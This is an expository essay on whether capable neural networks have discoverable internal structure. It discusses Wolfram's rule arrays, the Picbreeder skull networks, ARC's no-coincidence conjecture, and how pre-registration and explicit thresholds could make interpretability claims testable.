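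## Capable models in which no structure can be found

Suppose a team announces that a language model writes working software but that they can find no structure inside it. The team would be denying the most basic of the field's four assumptions, that a capable network has a short description. To make the claim credible, they would need to show that:

- the model succeeds on tasks it did not meet in training, so it can't simply have memorised the answers
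- their methods find structure in networks of similar size where researchers know it exists, and find none in null models
- the same methods find none in this model, down to a stated level of precision.

No result so far meets all three conditions. A few come close enough to suggest what such an anomaly might look like.

### Wolfram's rule arrays

In *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning?* (2024), the physicist and software developer Stephen Wolfram studied learning in systems so simple that he could draw everything that happens inside them. He started from cellular automata, rows of black and white cells in which a fixed rule sets each cell's colour at the next step from its current colour and its neighbours'. In Wolfram's "rule arrays", each cell can follow either of two rules at each step, and these choices correspond to a neural network's weights.

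To train an array, he changed the rule at one random place and kept the change unless it made the result worse. In one task, a pattern growing from a single black cell had to die out after exactly 50 steps. In another, the array had to compute a simple function with a few jumps. The position of a black cell in the first row gave the input, and its position in the last row gave the answer. One run used 50,000 random changes, and repeated runs almost always succeeded.

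When Wolfram looked at how the arrays did this, he saw no identifiable mechanism, and each run ended in a different, complicated pattern. He attributes this to computational irreducibility, the idea that for some processes, no method of predicting the outcome is faster than running every step. In his view, training finds a complicated process that happens to give the right answers, much as someone might build a wall from whatever stones are lying around. He concludes that we can't expect a general explanation of how a trained system works, but he allows for "pockets of computational reducibility", regularities that people could discover inside an irreducible process.

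Wolfram judged the arrays mostly by eye, not with a method known to find hidden mechanisms. He expects the processes to be irreducible but has not proved it. Training on the function task also did little to favor a general method, because the examples included every valid input.

The result also depends on how one trains the array. A person can solve the 50-step task by putting one copy of the second rule in the right place, but random changes normally miss this solution. On a task of this kind, Wolfram instead tried every possible change at each step and kept the best one. Starting from a uniform array, this led to a solution he calls very "mechanical", though the same procedure got stuck on the function task.

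His comparison of sizes is more useful here. For some small logical functions, he built arrays by hand that he could understand, and they were considerably larger than the trained ones. The trained array was therefore already the shorter description, but nobody could understand it. This is evidence against the assumption that people can understand a network's shortest description, though not against the existence of such a description.

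### Two networks that draw the same skull

Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures, allows a more controlled comparison. Each picture came from a small network that takes the position of a pixel and returns its colour. A visitor saw 15 pictures and chose one or more as parents, and an evolutionary algorithm varied the weights and wiring of their networks to produce the next generation. The site set no target, but visitors bred pictures that looked like butterflies, apples and a skull.

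Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, converted the skull network into an ordinary layered one without changing what it computes. They then trained a second network of the same shape, starting from random weights, to draw the same skull. They used stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard method, which repeatedly adjusts all the weights slightly to reduce the error. The two skulls look identical. Each network has only one possible input per pixel, so the researchers could also draw every neuron's complete activity as a picture.

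In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists, separate neurons correspond to parts such as the eyes and mouth, and the whole network contains only 24 distinct patterns. In the SGD network, the two halves don't match until the output layer, and many neurons show fine, irregular patterns that look nothing like a skull. Changing one weight in the evolved network alters the height of the mouth, and changing another makes the skull wink. In the SGD network, changing a single weight only distorts the picture. Kumar and colleagues call the SGD network's internals a fractured entangled representation, because the network computes the same thing separately in several places and mixes things that should be independent.

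Perhaps the SGD network is just as orderly as the evolved one, but along directions that combine several neurons. Kumar and colleagues checked this by examining the activations along their principal components. They also moved the weights in random directions, which doesn't depend on how one describes the activations. The evolved skull still changed in meaningful ways, while the SGD skull still fell apart. These results answer the objection about directions fairly well, though neither check would detect an unfamiliar kind of order.

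Duplicate neurons may hide some of a network's order. In *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, Do, Shah and colleagues (2026) repeatedly deleted one neuron from each pair with nearly the same activity and retrained the rest. This cut one network from 5,477 weights to 343, and the surviving neurons were much more symmetrical. Three standard pruning methods left the same number of weights but no comparable order. However, the retraining may have created the order instead of uncovering it. Order also peaked at a particular number of layers, which differed from picture to picture.

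SGD can also produce orderly networks directly. In *Are UFOs Real?*, Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026) trained a second network to compress the original network's activations, and rewarded the original for making them easy to compress. With this reward, a network trained to draw the Picbreeder butterfly developed much more regular internals, while its output stayed nearly identical.

The same reward helped a transformer learn division modulo 97. Networks often memorise the training examples for this task long before they can solve new ones, a delay known as grokking. The ordinary transformer fitted its training examples in under 1,000 steps but needed about 79,000 to generalise. With the reward, the typical run generalised in about a twelfth as many steps. This supports the argument that networks generalise by finding regularities, although modular arithmetic is an extremely regular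 task.

We should be careful about blaming SGD for the disorder in its skull network. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (2026) points out that evolution could change the network's wiring, while the SGD network had a fixed shape. The paper also describes a rerun of Picbreeder with AI models in place of visitors. The skull network they produced was much less fractured than the SGD one, but it did not divide neatly into features such as a mouth that opens.

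Internal order may also have practical effects. *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) tests whether orderly networks forget less than disorderly ones when they train on something new. If order explains any advantage, orderly networks should do better only on changes that fit their internal organisation. The paper therefore also tests a change that does not fit, a version of the skull with an X, which should cause forgetting in both kinds of network.

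The skull comparison shows that a network can produce the right output without using the tidy method known to exist for the task. This is a serious warning against inferring a network's structure from the regularity of its task. But a fractured network still has parts, even if it has too many, and drawing one fixed picture requires no generalisation. Kumar and colleagues look for similar fractures in language models. GPT-3, a model from 2020, correctly added three pencils, two pens and four erasers in all three trials, but failed every time with the same numbers of chickens, ducks and geese. This suggests that GPT-3 did not have a single general method for counting, but it is weak evidence about the much stronger models of 2026.

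### Six vision models

If more capable models had less structure that people could find, we might expect their features to be harder to interpret. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) tested this on six vision models in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*. Two were classifiers trained on labelled images, and four were foundation models, which learn from much broader data and serve as a basis for many applications.

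The researchers trained SAEs on each model and showed people what activated the resulting features. In one test, participants clicked on the part of a new image where they thought a feature would respond. In another, they described the feature in words. The researchers scored how well each description matched the images and how closely different people's descriptions agreed. They analysed about 13,400 responses from 377 participants.

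All four foundation models did worse than the classifier of the same size. On the clicking test, where chance is 50, the classifier scored 86 and the foundation models between 71 and 80. Colin and colleagues then calculated rank correlations between these scores and the models' performance on three tasks:

| Task | Clicking | Match of descriptions to images | Agreement between descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
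| Classifying images | −0.48 (*p* = 0.33) | −0.60 (*p* = 0.21) | −0.48 (*p* = 0.33) |
| Dividing images into labelled regions | −0.54 (*p* = 0.27) | −0.77 (*p* = 0.07) | −0.69 (*p* = 0.13) |
| Grouping parts of the same object | 0.12 (*p* = 0.82) | 0.09 (*p* = 0.87) | −0.12 (*p* = 0.82) |

None of the correlations is statistically significant, and Colin and colleagues conclude that capability and interpretability are largely independent. Six models are too few to support that conclusion. The study had many participants, but each model contributes only one point to a correlation. With six points, a correlation must be stronger than about 0.81 in either direction to reach the usual threshold for significance. A rough 95% interval around the −0.60 in the table runs from −0.95 to 0.41, so the results are compatible with a strong trade-off between capability and interpretability, no relationship,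 or a moderate positive one.

It did find a strong correlation between interpretability and how concentrated a feature's activity is in one part of the image (0.91 for the clicking test). This suggests designers could make features easier to understand without giving up capability. DINOv3, whose training rewards local features, is among the most capable of the six and scored about 80 on the clicking test.

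Participants felt most confident about DINOv2, even though it had the lowest score on the clicking test. Colin and colleagues also found a problem with an older test, in which people choose which of two images activates a feature. When they replaced the example images with nearly uninformative ones, people still chose correctly 60% of the time for one model and 54% for another. A researcher who assumed a baseline of 50% for both would have ranked the two models in the wrong order.

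All six models scored well above chance, so none of them is a capable model without structure. The study shows that people understand the features of some models better than those of others, at least when the features are extracted with SAEs.

### The no-coincidence conjecture

The Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* (2025) tries to formalize the belief that structure exists. The center (ARC), a non-profit that studies the theory of AI alignment, starts from the mathematician Timothy Gowers's suggestion that when an apparent outrageous coincidence occurs in mathematics, there is a reason for it. If 11% of the digits of π turned out to be 3s instead of 10%, for example, we would expect an explanation. ARC likewise expects an explanation for why a trained network predicts its training data far better than one with random weights would.

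The formal version concerns reversible circuits, which give different outputs for different inputs and so can run backwards. Such a circuit *C* takes and returns 3*n* bits. It has property P if no input ending in *n* zeros gives an output ending in *n* zeros.

Random circuits should almost never have this property. There are 2²ⁿ inputs that end in *n* zeros. If the circuit scrambled them randomly, each would have a chance of 2⁻ⁿ of giving an output that also ends in *n* zeros. The probability that none of them does is roughly

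(1 − 2⁻ⁿ)^(2²ⁿ) ≈ e^(−2ⁿ)

For *n* = 10, about a million inputs each have a 1 in 1,024 chance of producing a hit, so we would expect about a thousand. The probability of no hits is about 1 in 10⁴⁴⁵. Yet some circuits have the property for an obvious reason. For example, a circuit that flips every bit turns final zeros into final ones.

ARC conjectures that every circuit with property P has some such reason, and that a computer can check it. More exactly, it conjectures that there is an efficient checking program that takes a circuit and a string of advice, and that:

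- for every circuit with property P, some reasonably short advice makes the program accept
- for 99% of random circuits, no advice makes it accept.

The advice doesn't have to prove that the circuit has the property. Suppose a circuit leaves its first *n* bits alone and scrambles the other 2*n* with no pattern. It then has about a 37% chance of having property P, so advice that points out the untouched bits makes the property unsurprising, and the checker should accept it. This is why ARC asks the checker to reject only 99% of random circuits. Requiring it to reject every circuit without the property would make the conjecture equivalent to NP = coNP, a much stronger claim about short proofs, which most complexity theorists doubt.

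"Reasonably short" means that the length of the advice grows no faster than some fixed power of the circuit's size. The advice is tiny compared with a list of all 2²ⁿ results, but it could be longer than the circuit. The conjecture is therefore similar, but not equivalent, to the assumption that capable networks have short descriptions. It is also a claim that one surprising property has a reason, not that the whole network has a compact description.

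One puzzling circuit could not refute the conjecture, because someone could add it to the checker as an exception. A refutation would have to show that every efficient checker either fails to accept some circuits with the property, whatever advice it gets within the limit, or accepts too many random circuits. ARC says such a result might make it lose faith that neural networks are explainable in its sense and move to a new research direction. Few groups have named a result that would make them give up a core assumption. ARC adds that the conjecture could also fail for an uninteresting reason, such as a flaw in its wording.

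The conjecture also depends on property P being rare. Jacob Hilton, a researcher at ARC, writes that ARC would otherwise have to abandon it, because there would be no outrageous coincidence to explain. It may also be possible to refute the conjecture indirectly. The post *amplifying the computational no coincidence conjecture* proves that, with one plausible extra assumption, the conjecture implies arbitrarily stronger versions of itself. Under that assumption, refuting one of the stronger versions would also refute the original.

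#### A version for neural networks

Dunbar and Aaronson (2025), in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, replace the circuits with neural networks. This requires random networks that behave like random functions. They showed that a very wide random network gives nearly independent outputs for different inputs exactly when its activation function (the operation each neuron applies to its input) is nonlinear and averages zero over normally distributed inputs. The S-shaped function tanh meets both conditions, but ReLU does so only if it is shifted down by a constant.

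Their version of the rare property concerns a network with *n* inputs, each −1 or 1, and *n* outputs. The network has the property if no input makes all the outputs negative. They conjecture that an efficient checker exists for this property too, but say they are agnostic about whether the conjecture is true.

As written, this property isn't rare. Each of the 2ⁿ possible inputs makes all *n* outputs negative with probability 2⁻ⁿ, so on average one input does so. If the outputs were independent, about 37% of random networks would have no such input, and no checker could accept all of them and still reject 99% of random networks. The conjecture probably needs only a small correction, such as considering only half of the outputs. We would then expect about 2^(*n*/2) inputs to make all of those outputs negative, and a network with no such input would again be an outrageous coincidence.

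Dunbar and Aaronson write that the conjecture's truth would be evidence that rare behaviour leaves detectable structure, and that its falsity would suggest inscrutable circuits are common and probably exist inside AI models. The second inference seems too quick, because the conjecture covers every circuit with the property, including deliberately scrambled ones, and Dunbar and Aaronson mention that cryptography can hide what a model does. A refutation that relied on scrambled circuits would be weak evidence about the circuits that training produces.

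#### Explanations that nobody can read

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) does not expect people to understand the explanations it is looking for. In *Competing with sampling*, ARC says that an explanation could be as large and incomprehensible as the network itself. A program would read the explanation and use it to estimate how the network behaves.

For example, suppose a model does something catastrophic only when three independent conditions are all true, and we want to know how often that happens. If each condition is true once in a million cases, all three are true once in 10¹⁸. Measuring that rate by running the model on random inputs would take about 10¹⁸ runs, but someone who knew the structure could estimate each condition's frequency separately, with about 3 million runs in total.

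ARC therefore proposes the matching sampling principle. Every network should have an explanation, roughly no larger than the network itself, that lets a program estimate the network's average output at least as accurately as random sampling does in the same time. The program must derive its estimate from the network's structure, not from sampled outputs, though ARC has not formally defined this requirement. To prevent an explanation from simply containing the answer, ARC requires the program to answer many randomly chosen questions about the network instead of one.

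The principle allows some facts to have no reason behind them. ARC describes a circuit whose output depends on only 10 of its 100 input bits and is 1 for 49% of their 1,024 combinations, purely by chance. The explanation only has to include which bits matter, because the program can then check the combinations one by one. A language model could similarly combine real structure with many facts that have no further explanation.

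### Can an explanation fit in a paragraph?

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argue that people should stop expecting to understand capable models in mechanistic detail. An advanced model's weights take up terabytes, they write, while an explanation that a person can hold in mind is perhaps a paragraph long, or less than a kilobyte. If a paragraph could capture the model's behaviour, they argue, we could probably have built a far smaller model. They quote Geoffrey Hinton, who said in 2018 that if simple rules could identify pedestrians in images, someone would have solved the problem long ago.

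They also argue that a compressed explanation loses the unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones. They mention a 2023 study of Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters. After months of work, researchers found a group of components that seemed responsible for one task, but these components did worse when the task's format changed slightly.

*Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones* (2026) makes a similar argument in more formal terms. It cites a "Complexity Gap Theorem", according to which any explanation much simpler than a model must fail on some inputs. The paper goes further and concludes that the valuable part of a model is exactly the unexplainable part. But the theorem doesn't establish how many inputs an explanation would fail on or whether they matter. An explanation that was wrong about one sentence in a billion could still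 be very useful. The paper also accepts that partial explanations can narrow the most dangerous blind spots.

The comparison between a terabyte and a paragraph assumes that one person must hold the explanation of the whole model in mind at once, but an explanation can be useful without that. Nobody understands an entire airliner at once, but engineers can look up the part they need in thousands of pages of documentation. An explanation of a model could take up a gigabyte, too long for anyone to read in full, and still be a thousand times shorter than the weights. Hinton's remark likewise rules out an explanation made of a handful of simple rules, but not one made of a million fairly simple rules.

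Christopher Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, replies that biologists aren't discouraged by the complexity of living things, and that neural networks should be easier to understand because they are closed, deterministic systems that we built ourselves. Researchers can record and change anything inside a network, which is a good reason to expect better experiments but not short explanations. Wolfram's arrays are also closed, deterministic and man-made, and he couldn't see how they worked.

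*From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* gives a mathematical reason to hope for structure in capable models. Deep networks of moderate size can approximate any function that breaks down into a moderate number of simpler functions, each of which depends on only a few variables. If the tasks we care about break down this way, orderly networks for them exist. But the skull network shows that training may produce a disorderly one anyway.

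Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend studying patterns of activity across many neurons, as meteorologists study weather systems instead of molecules, and they report that researchers can use such patterns to make models more honest. They do not deny that models have structure. If this approach works, the patterns are regularities in the network that can be described much more briefly than the weights. So the argument is mainly about the level at which useful regularities exist and how completely they describe the model. It would become an argument against structure only if the high-level patterns failed too.

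### How much a negative result should change our minds

A method that finds nothing in a capable model is evidence that the model has no structure, but how strong this evidence is depends on the method. Let *s* be the probability that the method reports structure when it exists, and *f* the probability that it does so when there is none. If the method reports nothing, Bayes' rule says that

new odds of absence = old odds of absence × (1 − *f*) / (1 − *s*)

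With invented numbers, suppose we start with a 10% probability that a model has no structure, which means odds of 1 to 9. The method then finds nothing:

| *s* | *f* | Odds of absence multiply by | New probability of absence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.85 | 1.5 | 14% |
| 0.9 | 0.05 | 9.5 | 51% |
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 1.9 | 17% |
| 0.99 | 0.05 | 95 | 91% |

The methods in the top two rows both miss structure in 10% of the networks that have it. The first also reports structure in 85% of networks that have none, much like the labelling scores that are nearly as high for random networks as for trained ones. These false positives weaken its negative results, because it finds nothing in only 15% of networks without structure, which is barely more often than in networks with it. The second method correctly finds nothing in 95% of networks without structure, so its negative results are stronger evidence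 that structure is absent.

Researchers can estimate *f* by running the method on null models. Estimating *s* is harder because it requires networks whose structure is already known, and most of those are small. If a method detects 90% of known mechanisms in toy networks but only half of those in a large language model, the probability that structure is absent in this example falls from 51% to 17%. Pairs of networks like those of Sheppard and colleagues, which have nearly the same output but different degrees of order, could help check whether a method responds to order at all.

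### Telling the possible responses apart

When researchers find no structure in a capable model, the four explanations from the chemistry example remain possible: their method can't detect the structure, the structure is of a different kind than the one they looked for, humans can't understand the structure, or there is none.

To test whether an interpretability tool can detect structure that is present, researchers could insert a hand-written circuit into a copy of the model, continue training so that the surrounding weights adapt, and confirm by ablation that the model still relies on the circuit. Someone who doesn't know where the circuit is would then run the tool. If the tool misses it, the tool's failure to find structure in the original model is very weak evidence that none exists. If it reliably finds such circuits but nothing else, the model probably doesn't have much structure of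 the kind the tool looks for.

The model could still have another kind of structure, so the researchers should try methods with different assumptions, such as ones that allow curved features or decompose the weights. If one of these methods produces an account of the model, the researchers could test whether people can understand it. They could choose new interventions and ask a group of people with plenty of time and notes to predict the effects from the account alone. They could then have a program predict the effects by mechanically processing the same account, with no other information. If the people predict well, the original instrument was designed to find the wrong kind of structure. If only the program predicts well, the structure is real but those people can't understand it.

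If human understanding is the only test, researchers can't easily tell structure that nobody can grasp from no structure. ARC's comparison with sampling doesn't rely on human understanding. Researchers would fix an explanation of the model, choose questions about its behaviour at random, and have a program use the explanation to estimate the answers. They would then compare its estimates with those from sampling in the same computing time. They should repeat the comparison on random networks, because ARC expects its methods to match sampling even there. If the program beats sampling by a much larger margin on the trained model, that model has structure, whether or not anyone can read the explanation. Sceptics and defenders could design the test together, since they should expect different results.

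Failure in the contest would be harder to interpret than success, which could show that a model has structure. An explanation might exist that nobody has found, and ARC has so far reported progress on cases such as random networks and trained networks with two layers. Nobody knows how often its methods would detect structure in a large language model. Until researchers can estimate that, losing the contest would be only weak evidence that a model has no structure.

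## Fixing predictions and thresholds before the experiment

Researchers who test a model for structure can usually find a way to keep the conclusion they prefer. If they find nothing with an SAE in layer 10, they can try layer 12. If the SAE's latents are hard to label, they can report reconstruction error instead. Each change may be sensible, but readers can't tell how many the researchers tried. Pre-registration means recording the hypotheses, the analysis and the thresholds for success before seeing the results, so that readers can distinguish predictions from explanations made afterwards.

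### What researchers record and what they may change

Pre-registration is common in medicine and psychology. In *Preregistering NLP research* (2021), van Miltenburg, van der Lee and Krahmer proposed it for natural language processing (NLP). They found only four papers in the field's main archive that mentioned it.

The researchers fill in a form on a site such as the Open Science Framework or AsPredicted, which records the date. They state what they expect to find, what they will measure, how they will analyse it, which data they will exclude and how much they will collect. They can keep the form private until they publish. They may depart from the plan if they report and explain each change. A researcher whose prediction fails can still add an auxiliary hypothesis to explain the failure, but the failure stays on record, and readers can see that the new hypothesis hasn't yet predicted anything.

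Registered reports go further than ordinary pre-registration, which doesn't oblige anyone to publish a failure. Reviewers assess the plan before the experiment, and the journal promises to publish the results if the researchers follow it. This stops journals from favouring positive results but requires more work from reviewers. Workshops at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, tried registered reports in 2020 and 2021, but according to *Reproducibility* (2025), AI conferences and journals still did not require pre-registration.

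### Where an interpretability study leaves room for choice

An interpretability researcher makes at least six choices that can change the result:

| Choice | How it can matter |
|---|---|
| Layer | A probe for parts of speech in BERT significantly beat randomised copies only in the middle layers |
| Dataset | A refusal feature found with chat data did not carry over to ordinary web text |
| Dictionary size | Larger SAEs share fewer latents across seeds |
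| Metric | An SAE with a frozen random decoder can match a trained one on probing but not on reconstruction |
| Threshold | Two latents with a cosine similarity of 0.6 match if the threshold is 0.5 but not if it is 0.7 |
| Examples shown | If a method works on a quarter of prompts, a paper can show only those |

The refusal example comes from *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which argues that interpretability claims must be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive.

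Four layers, three datasets, four dictionary sizes and three metrics allow 144 analyses. If a worthless method has a 5% chance of passing each one, a researcher who tries 20 independent analyses has a 64% chance of at least one pass. Analyses of the same model overlap, so the true figure would be lower. Someone who wants to report that a model has no structure can likewise choose settings at which the tool finds nothing.

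Such choices can reverse a conclusion even if the data stay the same. *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of predicting how often people will share a social media post. A model that predicts whether a post will get at least 10 shares can be nearly 100% accurate, because few posts get that many, while one that predicts the number of shares explains only about 35% of the variation. A researcher who tried both could publish only the first result.

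### A trial with six students

Hofman and colleagues designed a two-stage protocol. Before training a model, researchers record their question, data, measure of success and baselines. They can then experiment freely with the training data. Before they open the test data, they record the final model, any changes to their original entries, and whether they have already looked at that data. Interpretability researchers could similarly explore one set of prompts or training seeds and reserve another for testing.

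The researchers watched six PhD students use the protocol in 90-minute sessions. The students had to predict depression in teenagers from a survey with 12 possible measures of depression. Several needed reminders to commit to one plan. One registered a method for filling in missing answers and later decided that a different method would be better, but kept to the original because of the protocol.

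The researchers then asked what the students would do if the model scored worse on the test data than expected. Three said they would follow the plan. The other three described going back to the test data in ways that could bias the result if they didn't report doing so. Five of the six saw benefits in the protocol.

This is weak evidence that pre-registration works, since the study had no comparison group and did not measure whether anyone's estimates became more accurate. It does suggest that filling in a form isn't enough, because half of these students seemed to miss why they should open the test data only once, even though they had just used the protocol.

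### The debate in language research

*A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research* (Søgaard, Hershcovich and de Lhoneux, 2023) responds to the 2021 proposal with a dialogue between Zeny, who favours pre-registration, and Socart, who doubts it.

Socart points out that negative results are harder to establish than positive ones. One good experiment can show that a technique helps in some setting, but to show that it never helps, a researcher would have to try every implementation, architecture and dataset. Zeny concedes that pre-registration doesn't reduce this work, but says it would at least stop reviewers from judging negative results more harshly than positive ones. Claims that a model has no structure face the same problem. No list of experiments can cover every possible method, so researchers should register a narrower claim about particular methods and their sensitivity.

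Socart also worries that researchers will look at the data first and then register what they already know. Zeny suggests registering before collecting the data, but few NLP papers introduce new data. The problem is unusually severe in interpretability because anyone can download a public model and run an experiment in minutes without leaving a trace, whereas a clinical trial would be hard to run in secret before registering it. One solution is to test predictions on networks that nobody has examined. *Natural Ungrokking* (2026), a study of which rules a model retains during training, set aside three training seeds for this purpose before using them.

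In another exchange, Socart and Zeny discuss two imaginary researchers who expect the same technique to win. Ann finds that a rival technique is better and publishes that result, but misleadingly claims she had expected it. Bob keeps looking for datasets until he finds some on which his favourite wins. Socart thinks Ann serves science better than Bob. Zeny replies that Ann could relabel her work as exploratory. That seems right, because her finding is useful and the only problem is her account of how she got it.

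Søgaard and colleagues conclude that pre-registration should be required only for confirmatory work in areas where mistakes have serious consequences, such as medical or legal software. By that standard, an interpretability researcher exploring a toy model would not have to pre-register, but a company would if it wanted to justify releasing a model on the grounds that researchers had found no mechanism for deception in it.

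### Registrations that researchers keep themselves

Several interpretability papers from 2026 record their predictions in git, which tracks changes to files. *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (2026), which studies sign errors in mathematics, fixed the layers, the data split and six numerical pass thresholds for each model before any work on the held-out data. *Located but Not Releasable* (2026) also includes, for every test, wording written in advance for a failure. All three tests in its first stage failed. *Natural Ungrokking* has a third verdict, "unscoreable", for cases where the instrument fails its own check, so that a broken tool doesn't count for or against a prediction.

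These records are useful, but readers have to trust the people who keep them. *Written Instructions Versus Searched Prompts* (2026) acknowledges that only a private repository records when its plan was frozen. The paper prints a hash, a string of characters that would change if someone edited the plan, but this can't show that the plan came before the results. *Pre-registered tests of solid-state-physics-inspired LLM compression* (2026) describes a script meant to enforce its rules, but reports no evidence that the script ever ran. Posting a plan to a public registry would establish its date with almost no extra work.

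### McCann's four bars

In *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026), the independent researcher Jordan McCann tried to set pass marks for a complete explanation of a network. McCann studied a two-layer transformer with about 104,000 parameters that processes strings of three kinds of brackets. At each position, it outputs the current bracket, the number of brackets still open, and whether the string has been valid so far.

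McCann set four pass marks, or bars, and applied them first to one main network and then to four others trained from different seeds:

| Bar | What it compares | Pass mark | Main network | Other seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural | Outputs (KL divergence) | Below 0.0001 | 0.000174 | Three of four pass |
| Parametric | Weights (mean squared difference) | Below 0.001 | 0 | 0.26 to 0.30 |
| Causal | Predicted and measured effects of patching a component (correlation) | Above 0.99 | 0.9996 | 0.52 to 0.69 |
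| Predictive | Predicted and measured effects of ablating a component (correlation) | Above 0.99 | 0.9997 | Same measurement as above |

The main network seems to pass three thresholds and miss the fourth by a factor of 1.74, but McCann says the three passes are trivial. The explanation of the trained network is a labelled copy of it, so the weights must match.

The causal and predictive bars have a different problem. McCann originally planned to predict the effect of changing a component from its gradient. This failed badly, with correlations between −0.63 and 0.59 on the five seeds. McCann's diagnosis is plausible: once training has converged, gradients are close to zero and reveal little about the effect of a large change. The replacement, integrated gradients, adds up the gradient along the whole path from the component's average activation to its actual one:

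∫₀¹ *f*′(*t*) d*t* = *f*(1) − *f*(0)

Here *f*(*t*) is the network's loss when the activation is a fraction *t* of the way along the path. The right-hand side is, apart from its sign, the measured effect of replacing the activation with its average. Apart from small numerical errors, the prediction therefore equals the measurement whatever the network does. A pass mark can't prevent a rescue if the researcher may replace a failed predictor with one that is guaranteed to pass.

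McCann considers the behavioural bar the only substantive test of the main network. Comparing the network with a copy of itself would give zero here too, so McCann compares it with the correct answers. A score of 0.000174 means the network typically gives the right answer a probability of about 99.98%, but passing requires 99.99%. A network could pass by training for longer, even if nobody understood it. So none of the four results for the main network tests an explanation of how it works.

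McCann calls the thresholds pre-registered and refers to an earlier position piece, but does not cite a dated public registration. McCann reports "one deviation" from that piece, a different way of keeping weights small, but also describes changes to the predictor, the kind of explanation and the number of test samples. With a public registration, readers could have listed the changes themselves.

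#### The rotation hypothesis

The comparison across seeds was a proper test because it could fail, and most parts of it did. The networks behaved almost identically, but their weights differed by hundreds of times the amount the pass mark allowed, and the effects of components in one network poorly predicted those in another. This was partly expected, because *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* (2023) had already shown that standard training on similar bracket tasks can produce vastly different solutions.

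McCann proposed that the networks compute the same thing in rotated coordinates, like two maps of a town drawn with north at different edges. To test this, McCann calculated the rotation that best lines up two networks' activations on the same text. Without the rotation, an SAE trained on one network usually reconstructed another's activations worse than a constant guess. After the rotation, the SAE explained 98–99% of the variance in the bracket networks and 85–99% in nine versions of Pythia-70M trained from different seeds.

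The hypothesis also says that the rotation is uniformly random. This implies a precise value for its distance from the identity matrix *I*, which leaves everything in place:

‖*R* − *I*‖ ≈ √(2*d*)

Pythia-70M has *d* = 512 dimensions, so the distance should be 32.00. The measured average was 31.99.

Few predictions in interpretability are this exact, but Meehl would also ask how likely the result was if the hypothesis was false. It was very likely, because if two networks had nothing in common, the best rotation between their activations would also be close to random, and the distance would still be about 32. The measure can detect shared coordinates, since two checkpoints from one Pythia training run were only 16.8 apart. So a distance of 32 shows that separately trained networks use unrelated coordinates, which we should expect if they start from random weights, but not that a rotation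 makes them equivalent.

The recovery in reconstruction is weaker evidence than it seems. When McCann gave the SAEs for the bracket network random noise with the same mean and covariance as that network's activations, they explained 94–98% of the variance, almost as much as for the rotated activations. A harder test checks whether the same latents respond to the same text in both networks. On Pythia, the average correlation rose from between 0.01 and 0.08 to between 0.25 and 0.44 after rotation. This suggests that the networks partly correspond, but the correlations are far too low to support the claim that they are the same up to a rotation.

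McCann also predicts that steering vectors, which researchers add to activations to change a model's behaviour, should transfer between models after rotation. The paper lists this prediction as qualitatively confirmed on Pythia, but its evidence is that the vectors transferred badly *without* rotation.

#### Why do the decoder directions match?

One of McCann's results is hard to reconcile with the hypothesis. McCann compared SAEs trained on different Pythia models without applying any rotation. At least 99% of latents in the intermediate layers had a counterpart whose decoder direction had a cosine similarity above 0.5, and the average similarity was above 0.9. McCann says the decoders align while the encoders read from a rotated frame, but the paper doesn't explain how this could happen.

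An SAE's decoder directions have to add up to the activations, so if a random rotation separates two models' activations, it should separate their decoder directions too. In 512 dimensions, the closest of 4,096 unrelated directions to a given direction would typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.16. The reported match looks better than the one Paulo and Belrose found between two SAEs trained on the same model, though they used a stricter criterion.

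The SAEs may match because they started from the same random directions and hardly moved, much as the archetypal SAEs agreed because they shared a starting dictionary. McCann trained the Pythia SAEs on only about 65,000 tokens and does not say whether they had different starting points. Repeating the comparison with independent starting points would be an easy check. If the match disappeared, McCann would be right that decoder similarity is misleading, but the reason would be the shared starting points.

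The thresholds made failures visible and prompted a hypothesis with new predictions, which is how Lakatos thought a research programme should respond to them. Most of the predictions that have come true so far were not risky. McCann also worked alone and on small models, and leaves the test on models with more than 10 billion parameters open. Someone else could preregister that test now, with noise and randomised networks as baselines.

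### Forecasts in public

A simpler way to commit to a prediction is to publish a probability. In May 2024 the AI safety researcher Stephen Casper made ten forecasts about what Anthropic's next paper on SAEs would contain. The Manifold prediction market question *Will at least 8 of Stephen Casper's 10 accomplishments for SAEs happen* lists them. Casper gave a 99% chance that the paper would include experiments in which people inspect what activates a latent, and an 80% chance that it would include a hand-picked demonstration of a useful type of task. He gave 25% to finding and fixing a harmful behaviour present in the SAE's training data, and 5% to fixing a new bug absent from that data.

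The three forecasts Casper had rated at 80% or more came true, and the seven he had rated at 25% or less did not. The average squared difference between his probabilities and the outcomes was 0.02, where 0 is perfect and answering 50% to everything gives 0.25. This is less impressive than it sounds, because he knew that earlier papers had already done the first three things. The market was on whether researchers would achieve at least eight of the ten by late May 2025. Its creator resolved it as "no" after briefly inviting objections.

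These forecasts were about what researchers would publish rather than how networks work. Sharkey's prediction that parameter decomposition would avoid feature splitting is closer to what the field needs. If researchers regularly attached probabilities to such predictions, others could calculate how often each method's supporters were right.

### The case for free exploration

Chris Olah and Adam Jermyn, interpretability researchers at Anthropic, think that habits from mature sciences can mislead a young one. In *Reflections on Qualitative Research* (2024), they argued that interpretability researchers often don't yet know which hypotheses to consider. A physicist in the 1800s who listed possible sources of the Sun's energy would have left out nuclear fusion, so even a careful test of the listed options would have missed the answer.

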